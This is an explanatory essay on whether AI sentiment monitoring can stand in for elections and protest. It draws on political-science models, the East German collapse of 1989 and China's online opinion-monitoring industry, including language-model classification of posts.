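# Can AI Sentiment Monitoring Replace Elections and Protest as Government Feedback?

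## What do elections and protest do for a government, and what is sentiment monitoring?

Sentiment monitoring is the automated collection and analysis of what people say or do to estimate their mood and complaints. Companies use it to find out what customers think of a product, and governments use it to find out what citizens think of them. Governments can draw on social media posts, calls to a city hotline, petitions or camera footage of crowds. The Chinese state tracks online discussion for anything that could threaten officials or stability, a practice called *yuqing*, or public opinion monitoring. Some governments also try to forecast grievances or unrest from such data and act before anything appears in public. This is called predictive governance.

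Sentiment monitoring is attractive because it can help a government respond quickly. Suppose a city has an old water main. Over three days, posts and hotline calls about brown water rise from a handful to several hundred, nearly all from one district. Software groups them, maps them and alerts the water department, and on the fourth day a crew replaces the pipe. The residents get what they wanted without a protest or a campaign promise, and sooner than any election could have delivered it.

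Parts of this existed in China before the recent wave of AI. After a 2007 ordinance on open government information, most local governments set up websites with forums where citizens could ask questions or complain. *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, a 2016 study of Chinese counties by Chen, Pan and Xu, describes how an information office answers each complaint or forwards it to the right agency. The office is evaluated on how quickly and fully it handles complaints. The county's two top officials typically receive a regular summary, for instance every week.

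The same map of complaints would also show the police where a march is most likely to start. China's "city brains" are platforms that pool a city's data. The National Endowment for Democracy (2025), an American foundation that supports democracy abroad, counts them among the technologies that help autocrats stifle dissent. Chinese officials use the term "stability maintenance" for policing, surveillance and mediation meant to prevent unrest, so fixing the pipe and detaining the person who was organising the neighbours can both count as success.

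### Government by measurement

The idea that a good enough measurement could make voting unnecessary is older than the technology. In 1955, three years after the UNIVAC computer correctly predicted a US presidential election, Isaac Asimov published "Franchise", a short story set in 2008. A computer called Multivac picks one citizen, Norman Muller of Bloomington, Indiana, to represent the whole electorate. Multivac combines his answers to its questions with other data to calculate the result an election would have had, and this replaces the election. Muller never chooses a candidate, but he ends the story proud that Americans have exercised their franchise through him.

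Larson (2018) opened *Who needs democracy when you have data?*, an article for *MIT Technology Review*, with this story and saw an approximation of Multivac in China. Hu Jintao, who led China from 2002 to 2012, had allowed a modest political thaw that gave people some ways to bring grievances to the top leadership. According to the article, Xi Jinping reversed that trend and turned to surveillance, AI and big data to understand a population of 1.4 billion.

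The comparison with Multivac is good up to a point. Multivac's answer determines who becomes president, whereas Chinese officials read the results of sentiment monitoring and then decide for themselves what to do. Asimov's Americans no longer vote, but if the machine works, they can still get a different president when they lose patience with the current one.

### Five things elections and protest do

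Whether monitoring can replace elections and protest depends on what one thinks those two are for. They can inform rulers, punish or remove them, choose their successors, express consent, and show citizens how many others share their views.

A ballot gives rulers rather crude information because it combines a person's views on schools, wages and water into one mark every few years. Rulers still learn from elections, even those they control. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of research on dictatorships, cites a finding that autocracies spend more on education and social welfare after a bad election result. Protest is evidence of how strongly people feel as well as what they want, because marchers give up time and sometimes their liberty. Sentiment monitoring is a serious competitor as a source of information for rulers, since it runs all year and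 can track opinion on a single street.

Elections also let people punish a government. Egorov and Sonin define democracy by people's regular opportunity to replace the government by voting. Without that opportunity, people can only protest or, at the extreme, revolt. Suppose the water main burst because the mayor had bought cheap steel from a relative. The repair ends the complaints, but the mayor keeps the job, and perhaps the relative keeps the contract. Voters who learned of the deal could have ended both the mayor's tenure and the contract.

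An election also dismisses one ruler and chooses the next in the same act. Protest can bring down a president without settling who comes next. A monitoring system might show that 70% of a province dislikes its governor, but somebody still has to pick a replacement. The system could be asked whom people would prefer, and that person appointed, as with Multivac, but this would require a ruler willing to be bound by the answer.

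People disagree about whether consent is a separate function. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the OSCE's *International Standards of Elections* reproduces, makes the will of the people "the basis of the authority of government" and requires that it be expressed in periodic and genuine elections, with a secret vote or its equivalent. In the 1920s, as Fearon (2006) explains in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, the German jurist Carl Schmitt argued that a democracy is a government that rules according to the people's will, and that elections and parliaments are just one possible way to find out what that will is. On this view, a government that acted on accurate enough monitoring would be democratic. Fearon notes that even Hitler's regime could qualify if its policies matched the popular will.

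The central question is whether consent is a state of mind that someone else can detect or an act that a person has to perform. In medicine it is an act, so a surgeon who correctly predicts that a patient would agree to an operation does not yet have the patient's consent. If political consent works the same way, making sentiment monitoring more accurate would not give a government the consent of its citizens.

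The last function, and the easiest to overlook, is to inform citizens about each other. People know how their own lives are going but have only a vague idea of how everyone else is doing. Fearon models a country where citizens can unseat a ruler only if enough of them rebel, and where rebelling is dangerous, so nobody wants to do it alone. If citizens can see only how they themselves are treated, and small protests stay invisible, the only stable outcome is that the ruler keeps everything. Elections change this in two ways. The published results show everyone how other citizens judged the ruler. And because elections are held on a known schedule, if the ruler cancels one or blatantly rigs it, everyone finds out at the same time and knows that the others have too.

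A large protest has a similar effect. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) cites an account in which the extent of discontent in East Germany became commonly understood only after the public had turned out in the streets. Sentiment monitoring gives its information only to the government. The residents with brown water may never learn that several hundred neighbours complained in the same week, and a quick repair makes them less likely to find out.

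So a government could claim that monitoring had replaced elections and be right about the first function while being wrong about the other four.

### Responsiveness and accountability

Two words keep these functions apart. Responsiveness is how far officials do what citizens ask, for whatever reason. Accountability is citizens' power to punish or remove officials who do not. Chen and colleagues draw the line in much the same place, and they point out that responsiveness can come from mere benevolence, or from a lucky match between what officials want and what citizens want. (Their notion of accountability is wider, since it includes punishment by an official's superiors. For a comparison with elections, the citizens' own power is what counts.)

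In an autocracy, an official may answer a complaint for fear of a crowd or of the next level of government, as the same researchers found when they posted requests to county forums. The city with the water main is responsive, but nothing in the example makes it accountable. If next year's budget is tight, or the complaints come from a district nobody in city hall cares about, the residents have no way to make the city act.

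It can be hard to tell from outside whether a government acted because it learned something or because it felt pressure. In late 2022 protesters in China held up blank sheets of A4 paper, and the government then lifted its COVID restrictions. In an interview with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2023), the political scientist Martin Dimitrov said that in this case people spoke and the government responded, but he granted that the government should by then have known full well what citizens wanted. He also noted that no archives are open yet. If the leadership did know, the protest supplied something other than information, such as pressure.

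### How autocrats listened before computers

Autocrats have never relied on elections alone to learn what people think. Dimitrov, who worked through communist party and secret police archives, lists 14 mechanisms for assessing discontent and divides them into information that citizens volunteer and information that the state extracts. The state extracts information through informers and other surveillance. It was also extracting information when East Germany systematically collected jokes about the regime and when Bulgarian state security once reported on what people were dreaming. Officials did not know what to do with such material, since a person who tells a joke about the dictator may oppose him or may just enjoy jokes.

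The main voluntary channel was the complaint or petition, which Dimitrov considers very reliable. Someone who writes in about an unpaid pension has no reason to lie, while someone who suspects surveillance may feign loyalty. Dimitrov expected complaints to rise in Eastern Europe as the communist regimes approached collapse, but they fell. Party insiders took the decline to mean that people had lost trust and no longer believed complaining would help. A monitoring system that treated fewer complaints as a sign of contentment would have reported rising satisfaction when trust was falling.

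Egorov and Sonin add secret opinion surveys, controlled elections and the press to the list, and each has drawbacks. A free press informs the ruler, but it gives citizens the same news. Secret services keep their findings from the public, but the ruler has to share power and money with them in return. When an election is rigged, the ruler probably sees the same doctored total as everyone else, and has only the advantage of knowing how much effort went into producing it. According to Egorov and Sonin, the available evidence is inconsistent with dictators counting the real votes in private and then announcing false ones.

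### The dictator's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe named the problem that underlies all these devices, which is that a dictator can command applause but cannot tell whether people mean it. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Wintrobe, 1998) gives the example of the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent him every prize they had for it, and their envoys begged him to sing after dinner and clapped wildly, so he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

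The more a ruler threatens people, the more they hide their views. A ruler who represses more therefore knows less about his support and has more reason to feel insecure. This problem is called the dictator's dilemma.

The subjects are practicing preference falsification, the economist Timur Kuran's term for saying in public something other than what one privately thinks because of social or political pressure. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) defines a person's private preference as the position they would take in a secret ballot. When deciding what to say in public, people weigh the rewards and punishments attached to each position against the discomfort of betraying their own view. People also falsify their preferences outside dictatorships, as when an academic pretends to accept a fashionable theory, an example Kuran gave Mounk in *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*.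 Under a dictatorship, however, preference falsification leaves many people waiting for somebody else to protest first. Each person who joins a protest can make it safe enough for the next to join, and such a chain is called a protest cascade.

Gehlbach and colleagues turned Wintrobe's idea into a small formal model, which helps to show what a ruler actually loses. Let $p$ be the chance, before any evidence comes in, that the ruler is popular. A popular ruler always sees public support. An unpopular one sees it with probability $q$, and $q$ rises with repression, because frightened people cheer. After seeing a cheering crowd, the ruler should put the chance of being popular at

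$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}.$$

Suppose $p$ is 40%. In a mild regime, where an unpopular ruler would get cheers only 10% of the time ($q$ = 10%), cheering raises the estimate to about 87%. In a harsh regime, where $q$ is 90%, cheering raises it only to about 43%.

The ruler then has to decide whether to mobilise the security forces, which is costly and may be pointless, or hold them back, which may be fatal. Repression complicates this decision by making public support harder to judge, but it also makes mobilising cheaper because the forces are already on the payroll. In the model, a very repressive ruler mobilises whatever the crowd does, while a mildly repressive one can trust the cheers. Rulers are caught by surprise at levels of repression in between, when one who was unlikely to be popular in the first place gambles that the support is real. Gehlbach and colleagues put Nicolae Ceaușescu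 of Romania in this group. In December 1989 he stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest expecting applause, but the crowd jeered him, and he was dead within four days.

In their basic model, the opposition is as uninformed as the ruler. Sentiment monitoring therefore appeals to rulers, who might learn the truth while the opposition still has to guess. Dimitrov doubts that the dilemma was ever as hopeless as the classic literature suggested, because single-party communist regimes have tended to last a long time. He thinks rulers can solve it even without AI by investing patiently in gathering information.

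### What would count as success

The claim that monitoring can do what elections and protest do for a government is too vague to test, but it can be split into three narrower questions that evidence can help answer.

By Kuran's definition, sentiment monitoring is accurate if its estimate matches what people would say in a secret ballot, including those who have learned to say nothing. A government can know that the water is brown and still not fix the pipe, so judging whether it acts on the data means looking at what officials do after the data arrive, and for whom. Whether monitoring prevents collapse depends on the type of threat. By a count that Egorov and Sonin report, coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002, and a ruler could know public opinion perfectly and still miss a plot among the generals.

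## Do regimes collapse because rulers misjudge discontent?

In 1989 communist governments fell across Eastern Europe within a few months, surprising their leaders, the people who overthrew them and nearly all foreign observers. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran attributed the surprise to preference falsification, which means hiding one's real views in public. He argued that it had misled everyone about the chances of an uprising, including the people who were hiding their views, and that public opposition could grow explosively once enough of them lost their fear.

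Sentiment monitoring ought to prevent this kind of collapse, because a ruler who knew what people privately thought would have time to make concessions or arrests. But Kuran's model of such collapses suggests that the ruler would need to know more than that.

### Ten people and one small change

Each person in the model joins the protest only once a certain share of the population is already protesting. This threshold is lower for people who hate pretending and higher for people who fear the police.

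In a hypothetical population of ten people, the thresholds for joining a protest are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100% of the population already protesting. The person at 0% protests whatever anyone else does, so 10% of the population protests. The next most willing people need to see 20%, so they and everyone else stay at home.

Now suppose one of the two people at 20% has a run-in with a policeman, and their threshold drops to 10%. They join the lone protester, which makes two. That is enough for the other person at 20% to join, and three protesters are enough for the person at 30%. The others join in turn, up to the person at 80%. Nine of the ten end up protesting, and the person at 100% never joins because they need everybody to be protesting already.

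The average threshold has moved only from 47 to 46, so anyone tracking it would barely notice the change. They might well be alarmed by a larger but harmless shift. If the five most cautious people each became ten points bolder, the average would fall from 47 to 42. But the second-boldest person would still need to see 20% of people taking part and would see only 10%, so no one else would join.

Thresholds also depend on more than mood. All ten people could hate the government equally, both before and after the change, and differ only in how frightened they are. A secret ballot would then show 100% disapproval both times, so a ruler with perfectly accurate sentiment monitoring could still fail to foresee the revolution.

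### What a ruler would have to measure

The ruler needs to know how many people have thresholds just above the current level of visible protest. Let $F(x)$ be the share of people whose threshold is $x$ or lower. Protest keeps growing while $F(x)$ is greater than $x$, and it stops at the first level where the two are equal. In the original group, $F(10\%)$ is 10%, so protest stops at one person. After the change, $F(10\%)$ is 20%, and $F(x)$ stays greater than $x$ until protest reaches 90%.

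To estimate $F$ directly, the ruler would have to ask people a conditional question, such as "Would you go if a tenth of the city were already there?", and get honest answers from those with the most reason to lie. Some of them would not know the answer, because people who have never seen a thousand others defy the government can only guess how they would react.

Behaviour is probably better evidence than speech. The police could look at who came last week, who watched from the pavement, who came back after the arrests, and how many in the crowd were there for the first time. Phone location data could supply much of this. But most of this evidence exists only once there is a protest to observe, and by then the ruler may have a week or two left to use it.

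The national share of protesters is also a simplification, since people presumably care more about what their friends are doing than about strangers in a distant city. That idea is easy to simulate on a computer, and versions of it later contributed to the belief that Twitter and Facebook explained the Arab uprisings of 2011. Slee (2012) argues in *What Cascade Theories Don’t Tell Us* that important things were lost when the models were applied to real revolts. If he is right, rulers should be as wary of the models as journalists should be. And if friends do matter most, a ruler needs to know whose behavior each person watches, as well as everyone's threshold for joining.

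Even complete knowledge of people's grievances and fears might not settle the matter. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann shows why with a different ten-person model. In *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann, 1997), a revolt succeeds if at least three of the ten take part, and everyone gains 1 if it does. Each person's cost of taking part is a random number between 0 and 1, known only to that person. People join if their cost is lower than the chance that they will be the decisive third protester. If each of the other nine joins with probability $c$, that chance is

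$$36\,c^2(1-c)^7,$$

and expectations are consistent with behaviour only when this equals $c$ itself.

Three values of $c$ satisfy the condition. In the first case, nobody joins and the regime never falls. In the second, each person joins with a probability of about 4% and the regime falls about 0.5% of the time. In the third, each person joins with a probability of about 28% and the regime falls 57% of the time. The people, their grievances and the risks they face are the same in all three cases. Only their expectations of each other differ, and a ruler cannot infer those from anyone's opinion of the government.

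### Leipzig, autumn 1989

East Germany is a good test case because its secret police left a large archive. The regime had faced one earlier mass revolt, by 500,000 people in June 1953, and had suppressed it violently. Lohmann writes that mass demonstrations were unheard of for the next 36 years.

In the early 1980s, a small congregation began meeting every Monday at St Nicholas' Church in Leipzig to pray for peace. On 4 September 1989, about 1,200 people gathered there with banners demanding an open country, according to the Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*. From 25 September, Leipzigers demonstrated on thirteen Mondays in a row. Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall opened three days later.

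In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, Lohmann (1994) studied 42 of these Monday demonstrations, which came in five cycles between 1989 and 1991. She interprets them as a cascade in which each crowd gave protesters company and also made public what many people had known only privately about the regime. On this account, a protest has the most effect when turnout is higher than people expected, and a crowd of moderates is more persuasive than an equally large crowd of known radicals.

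The story fits the threshold model well, but almost any sudden revolution would, because nobody can observe the thresholds beforehand. Evidence gathered afterwards also has problems. *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* (Opp, Voss and Gern, 1995) draws on a survey of 1,300 Leipzig residents in late 1990, a large share of whom said they had believed their own actions could make a difference. Opp concludes that protesters overestimated their chances of changing the regime. Lohmann objects that the respondents already knew the revolution had succeeded, and doubts they would have given the same answers if it had failed. Opp replies that a survey still reveals more about the protesters' attitudes than a formal model with no data. Either way, what Leipzigers said in 1990 is weak evidence of what they would have told an official in August 1989.

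### What the Stasi knew

After the 1953 uprising, the ruling party, the SED, learned to have its secret police, the Stasi, report regularly on the state of the country. The Stasi did so until the end, using informers, opened mail and listening devices. Münkel (2024), who edited a selection of the reports in *Herbst ’89 im Blick der Stasi*, concludes that the Stasi was very well informed at every stage of the revolution and passed its knowledge on to the leadership.

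On 11 September, two weeks before the run of Monday demonstrations began, Stasi officers wrote that party members now hardly differed from non-members. By 6 November they were telling Egon Krenz, who had replaced Erich Honecker as leader in October, that the previous leadership had lost the people's trust for good.

It is less clear how much of this reached party leaders in time to matter. The September warning came from a series on popular mood that the Stasi wrote mainly for its own chiefs and sent to more readers as the crisis deepened that autumn. The reports meant for the party dealt mostly with particular incidents. In 1989, 57 of them concerned opposition groups and 35 the churches, while six concerned the economy and four the environment. A party leader who read them all would have learned a lot about dissidents but less about the rest of the population, who made up most of the 300,000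 people who demonstrated in Leipzig.

Honecker received 50 of the 239 domestic reports that the Stasi's central evaluation group wrote for the leadership that year. His handwritten marks show that he saw them, though Münkel leaves open whether he took them seriously. The Politburo's minutes for 1989 refer directly to just one report. It dates from 21 April and describes what activists were planning for the local elections of 7 May, and the minutes that mention it are from 9 May. This was nothing new. In 1976 the minutes also cite a single report, about a motorcycle factory that was polluting a river. (The count probably understates how much the leaders used the reports, since the Politburo often discussed events that the reports covered, and the Stasi's minister, Erich Mielke, also briefed Honecker in private.)

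*The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989* judges the Stasi more harshly than Münkel does. It argues that the Stasi failed to predict the revolution adequately and encouraged the party to resist reform by giving it a distorted picture of society. Stasi officers shared the party's ideological blind spots, and even during the revolution they believed that presenting party policy vigorously could cure the discontent.

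The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because Münkel also finds tunnel vision and ideological distortion in the reports. Apparently the Stasi was good at establishing facts, such as who was meeting and what they demanded, but bad at explaining them. It could count a crowd but had no means of telling how many more people were ready to join the following Monday. Outsiders also found East German opinion hard to measure. West Germany resorted to secret surveys by proxy. *Auf der Suche nach der schweigenden Mehrheit Ost* (Gieseke, 2015) examines these surveys and describes the fundamental difficulties of finding out what East Germans valued.

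### Knowing and being able to act

*Dictatorship and information* (Dimitrov, 2023) treats good information as what lets a ruler calibrate repression and concessions. That helps only a ruler who can still repress or concede. By the autumn of 1989 Honecker was running short of both options, so even if he had read and believed every report, they would have helped him little.

Concessions cost money, and the Stasi's own weekly reports described the economy as catastrophic. Concessions can also be dangerous. In a model by Buchheim and Ulbricht, insiders facing revolutionary pressure sometimes take a tough stance when they could have negotiated moderate reforms, which makes revolt possible. A regime that knows it is weak may still refuse to reform, because offering reform would reveal its weakness to everyone else.

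Repression had worked in East Germany in 1953 with the help of Soviet tanks. In 1989 Soviet leaders had other worries, and Mikhail Gorbachev was unwilling to send tanks. According to a review in The New York Review of Books of new histories of that year, the Soviet Politburo did not discuss Germany on the day the Wall came down.

The East German state still had armed men of its own, but neither the government nor the army tried to crack down when thousands of people gathered in the centre of Leipzig on 9 October. The sociologist Andreas Glaeser interviewed former Stasi officers and the dissidents they had tried to control. Glaeser regards the Stasi as always well informed about dissident activity, and so thinks its officers' failure to defend socialism by force needs explaining. In the threshold model, each Monday without shooting made the next one look safer and lowered thresholds again,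 whatever people thought of socialism.

East Germany is weak evidence that autocracies fall because rulers misjudge discontent. By September 1989 its secret police knew that even party members were abandoning the cause. The leaders mainly lacked money, an ally and the willingness to kill a large number of people. Better information might have helped several years earlier, when modest reforms could perhaps have been enough, but this is speculation.

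Romania fits the theory better. Nicolae Ceaușescu knew about the riots in Timișoara but misjudged how far the unrest had spread, and the rally he called to condemn them led to his fall. If he had known the mood in Bucharest, he would have cancelled the rally. But he would still have faced the riots, which followed almost a decade of severe shortages, and he fell when the army refused to keep using force.

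### How autocrats lose power

Most autocrats do not lose power through revolutions like these. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counts 303 rulers who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, which excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. Coups, which he defines as removal by any regime insider, military or civilian, account for 205 of them (68%). Popular uprisings removed 32 rulers, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20 and foreign powers removed 16. The public therefore played the leading part in about a fifth of these cases.

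The fall of a ruler is often not the end of a regime, and a regime's collapse is what monitoring is supposed to prevent. When gunmen killed Egypt's president Anwar Sadat, Hosni Mubarak took over and the same group stayed in charge. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, found that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War ended the regime as well. In *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), the same three political scientists count how regimes ended between 1946 and 2010:

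| How the regime ended | Share |
|---|---|
| Coup | 35% |
| Election | 26% |
| Popular uprising | 17% |
| Insurgency | 8% |
| Insiders changed the rules | 8% |
| Foreign powers imposed the change | 4% |
| The state dissolved | 2% |

Coups still come first, but by a much smaller margin than in Svolik's count of rulers. East Germany shows why counts of rulers and regimes can differ. Honecker's own colleagues deposed him on 18 October, which looks like an insider removal, but the crowds brought down the regime.

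Revolts have also become more common relative to coups as a way for autocrats to lose power. In *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2014) look at all autocrats who left office, including those who died of natural causes or reached a term limit. Military coups removed almost half of those who lost power in the 1960s and 1970s, but less than 10% in the decade before the paper was written. The share who fell amid a revolt rose from 4% during the Cold War to 12% after it, and reached a quarter in 2010–12, the years of the Arab uprisings. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute the change partly to the decline of military regimes and partly to social media, which make it easier for people to organise and to find out that others are angry too.

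Better knowledge of the public mood could have prevented at most roughly 43% of the collapses in the table, those brought about by uprisings and elections. Another 49% came through coups, rule changes by insiders, foreign interventions and the dissolution of states. Insurgents account for the remaining 8%, and rulers seldom need software to detect an armed rebellion.

The real share must be lower. In some of the elections, the ruling party expected to win and clearly misjudged the public mood. Others were fair elections held by regimes, usually military ones, that had already agreed to give up power. In some of the uprisings, such as East Germany's, the rulers had been warned. If half of the uprisings and half of the elections were surprises that a better-informed ruler could have averted, about a fifth of all collapses would have been preventable. Half seems generous, so a better guess is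 between a tenth and a fifth. This is still a guess because the data cover how each regime fell but not what its ruler knew.

The share could be higher for today's autocracies. Revolts have become more common relative to coups, at least up to 2012. Public anger also contributes to some coups. The officers who overthrew Egypt's king in 1952 chose a time when many Egyptians felt the government had failed them, which made it less likely that anyone would defend him. And a list of collapses leaves out the regimes that watched their people closely and survived. East Germany itself was in that group for 36 years, perhaps partly because of its informers.

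### Could the same tools reveal a plot?

If insiders are the greater danger, a ruler would want to point the technology at them. Geddes and colleagues set out what an insider weighs up before deserting a regime. In a stripped-down version of their formula, the insider deserts when

$$p\,(S + C) < (1-p)\,G.$$

Here $p$ is the insider's estimate of the chance that the regime survives. $S$ is what a loyal insider gains if it survives, $C$ is the punishment for having deserted, and $G$ is how much better off a deserter is than a loyalist if the regime falls. Suppose $S$ and $C$ are both 10 for a general, and $G$ is 5. He deserts once he thinks the regime's chance of survival is below 20%. If the ruler passes him over for promotion and $S$ drops to 2, he deserts once he thinks that chance is below 29%.

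A ruler can often tell who has a grievance without any technology. After the Iraqi coup of 1958, the new ruler, Abd al-Karim Qassem, fell out with his closest collaborator, Abd al-Salam Aref, and named him ambassador to Germany to get him out of the way. Aref returned to challenge Qassem and went to prison for it. A few years later Aref led the coup that overthrew Qassem, who must have known Aref was hostile.

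Sentiment monitoring is of little use for detecting a coup plot. It aggregates what large numbers of people say and do, while a coup needs the voluntary cooperation of only a few officers, who have strong reasons to keep quiet. Other surveillance tools could do more, for instance by transcribing every call an officer makes or mapping who meets whom. They would reinforce existing efforts, since security services already concentrate on party officials, officers and senior civil servants. About half of all coups already fail.

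False alarms would be a serious problem. Plotters are so rare among thousands of officers that even a good detector would mostly flag loyal ones. If the ruler purges them, he may turn them against him. Geddes and colleagues note that scholars have linked some coups to politicised promotions and the creation of rival paramilitary forces, and that some purged officers later led insurgencies.

Abolishing elections might make coups more likely. In data from Geddes and colleagues, the yearly rate of coup attempts was 14% in dictatorships that held no elections or offered voters no choice, compared with 9.6% in those that let several parties compete. Geddes and colleagues think that opponents with some chance of winning an election are less inclined to risk their lives in a coup, though safer regimes may also be more willing to hold elections.

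The ruler also has to trust whoever runs the surveillance. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, point out that a government that censors too much can become dependent for information on its security services, which can use this to advance their own agendas. Accurate reports on the public mood carry a similar risk, because they lower $p$ for every insider who reads them. On 13 October 1989 the Stasi sent two of its mood reports to eight members of the Politburo. Münkel thinks this unusually wide circulation was probably due to the power struggle then under way. Five days later Krenz, the party secretary responsible for security, replaced Honecker.

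## How does China monitor online opinion?

When the Beijing traffic police sought a company to monitor the internet for them, they estimated that they would need 10 to 15 bulletins a day about sensitive posts. At that rate, the bulletins would outnumber the Stasi's 239 reports from 1989 in less than a month.

The estimate comes from a procurement notice, a public document in which a Chinese office lists what it wants to buy. ChinaFile's *Message Control* draws on about 3,100 notices, dated between January 2007 and August 2020, for software and services that track online opinion. The buyers include a tax bureau in Kunming, a border inspection station in Shenzhen and the organisers of a garden show in Beijing. They mostly wanted to know what people were saying about them, and they rarely shared data with each other. In Beijing alone, about 40 party and state offices each sought its own system.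 The notices describe separate warning systems for individual offices, not a single system that reads the whole Chinese internet and reports national opinion to the leadership.

### How monitoring became an industry

In 2007, parents searching for their missing children exposed a brick kiln complex in Shanxi province that was holding more than 400 migrant workers, some of them children, in slave-like conditions. Outrage spread online faster than the authorities could contain it. The China Media Project, a research group, dates the start of the opinion monitoring industry to this scandal. By 2008, state media, private companies and universities were setting up centres to spot online trends that might hurt their clients. Five years later, the newspaper *Southern Weekly* reported that local governments made up 57% of those clients. The director of the monitoring centre at People's Daily Online,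 an arm of the party's main newspaper, compared his analysts to weather forecasters.

Government agencies were already commonly buying opinion monitoring when, in 2016, the State Council, China's cabinet, told agencies at every level to set up ways of monitoring public opinion and responding to it. Every department was supposed to monitor opinion, but only the police and the internet regulators were to investigate and punish speech that threatened social order or national security. According to ChinaFile, the directive all but required a fragmented system, in which superiors can judge each department by how well it steers public opinion in the desired direction.

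The result was steady demand from thousands of offices. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes a crowded market in which many firms sell overlapping products and no national provider dominates. A large share of the vendors belong to or grew out of state media, including *People's Daily*, the Xinhua news agency and China Radio International. Ohlberg suggests that closeness to the central authorities may appeal to buyers who have to report incidents to their superiors. One Xinhua subsidiary sells an internal channel through which local officials can report major incidents directly to Beijing.

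In *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance*, the political scientist Lynette Ong (2026) argues that China's online censorship works well because the party has used market forces, and that the bureaucracy could not have done it alone. Ong puts the industry's revenue at hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

### Following one post

Suppose a resident of a Chinese city films a glass filling with brown tap water and posts the video with the caption "Free tea again today. Thank you, Mayor Li!"

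*How Do Toothless Tigers Bite?* (Zhang, Xu and Liu, 2024) reports on three months of fieldwork in 2022 at the internet office of an urban district in eastern China, which the paper calls District T. The district has more than half a million residents and several universities. The office has seven formal employees, probably few of them with technical training, and is supposed to watch more than 60 social media platforms. It therefore subscribes to a service called Public Opinion Assistant, which comes in district, city and provincial versions.

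The software first has to copy the post, using a crawler, a program that repeatedly visits websites and stores whatever is new. Tibet's high court wanted a system that covered at least 30,000 websites and 3,000 forums, and a county police bureau in Fujian wanted new posts within a minute if possible and three minutes at most. In 2019 an internet office in Beijing's Yanqing district complained that audio and video were widespread and influential but hard to process. Models that handle images and sound as well as text can now turn a clip into a written description, so a system could find the brown water even if those words weren't in the caption.

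Next, the software discards nearly every post. District T's software keeps those that match a list of keywords, which includes the names of the city, the district, and its leaders, universities and landmarks, plus the nicknames and sound-alike words that people use to get around censors. Staff update the list when a new leader arrives or a new scandal breaks. The tea post gets through because it names the mayor, but a keyword filter would have missed it if the caption had ended after "today".

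A language model can look for posts that match a description, such as "complaints about public services in this district", and can recognise a complaint that uses none of the expected words. Public Opinion Assistant is advertised as scanning more than 180 million posts a day. If a small model costs 10 cents per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and each post takes 200 tokens, including instructions, reading them all would cost $3,600 a day. A vendor with hundreds of clients could pay that, though a district office could not. It would be cheaper to filter posts by keyword first and have the model read only those that remain.

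### Sorting by topic

The software then works out what the post is about. Older programs group posts that share words, or learn each category from many hand-labelled examples. Language models make this much easier, and a leak in early 2025 showed how somebody in China was using them for it.

Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found hundreds of gigabytes of data on an unsecured server linked to Baidu, the Chinese search company. The China Media Project analysed a small part of the data, which consisted of articles, mostly from 2024, each paired with the same instruction to a language model. The model was to act as "a meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" and put the article into one of 38 categories. The stated ultimate goal was to filter information for opinion monitoring services.

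Most of the 38 categories are routine topics such as "sports" and "culture". The three with the highest priority are military matters, social developments and current affairs. "Social developments" covers social problems, emergencies and "livelihood contradictions", so it would presumably include an article about brown tap water. The only specific example in any category is Taiwan's political situation, under current affairs. When the China Media Project gave Baidu's chatbot the instruction and an article, the chatbot returned a category in a format that other software can read.

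With this method, an official can create a new category by adding a sentence, instead of having someone collect and label a new set of examples, as the older method required. The labels can also be used to train a smaller, cheaper model to do the same job, which may have been why they were produced.

The leak is good evidence that someone had built this step, but it is unclear who ordered it. The China Media Project could not confirm that the data were Baidu's, or establish whether a company or a regulator had drawn up the categories. The sorting was also imperfect, since articles about officials sentenced for corruption appeared under both social developments and current affairs. The model was instructed only to sort articles by subject, not to judge whether they were true or how angry anyone was.

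### Scoring the mood

Sentiment scoring is used to detect anger. A simple program counts positive and negative words, so it would rate the tea post as satisfied because it contains "free" and "thank you" and nothing negative. A language model is much more likely to detect the sarcasm, especially if it also has a description of the video, and it can score the water and the mayor separately. It could still misread the post, because being invited to "drink tea" is Chinese slang for being questioned by the police, and the caption alone might suggest that the writer had been in trouble before.

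A more basic problem is that the score may not measure what these offices look for. They monitor what is called "negative" public opinion in Chinese, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a post counts as negative if officials see it that way, even if it isn't negative in any ordinary sense. While the researchers were in District T, people on several platforms made fun of the new mayor's taste in clothes. Many of them were presumably in a good mood, but the district treated the jokes as an emergency. A furious post about a foreign government might not count as negative at all.

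Even a perfect score of this kind would not show a ruler how people feel, because it would only show officials how embarrassing a post is, which is what the customer is paying for.

### Measuring how fast it spreads

Most posts go nowhere, so the software also measures how quickly a topic is growing. An officer in District T told Zhang and colleagues about a scandal at a local hospital that produced 5,226 critical messages in 24 hours. If the total grew at a constant rate from a single message, it doubled about every 1.9 hours. With a doubling time of $d$, the total reaches an alarm threshold of $K$ messages after

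$$t = d \log_2 K.$$

An alarm set at 100 messages would have gone off after about 13 hours. Setting it at 50 would have triggered it only one doubling time earlier, or slightly under two hours, and produced many more alarms about topics that were going to die out anyway.

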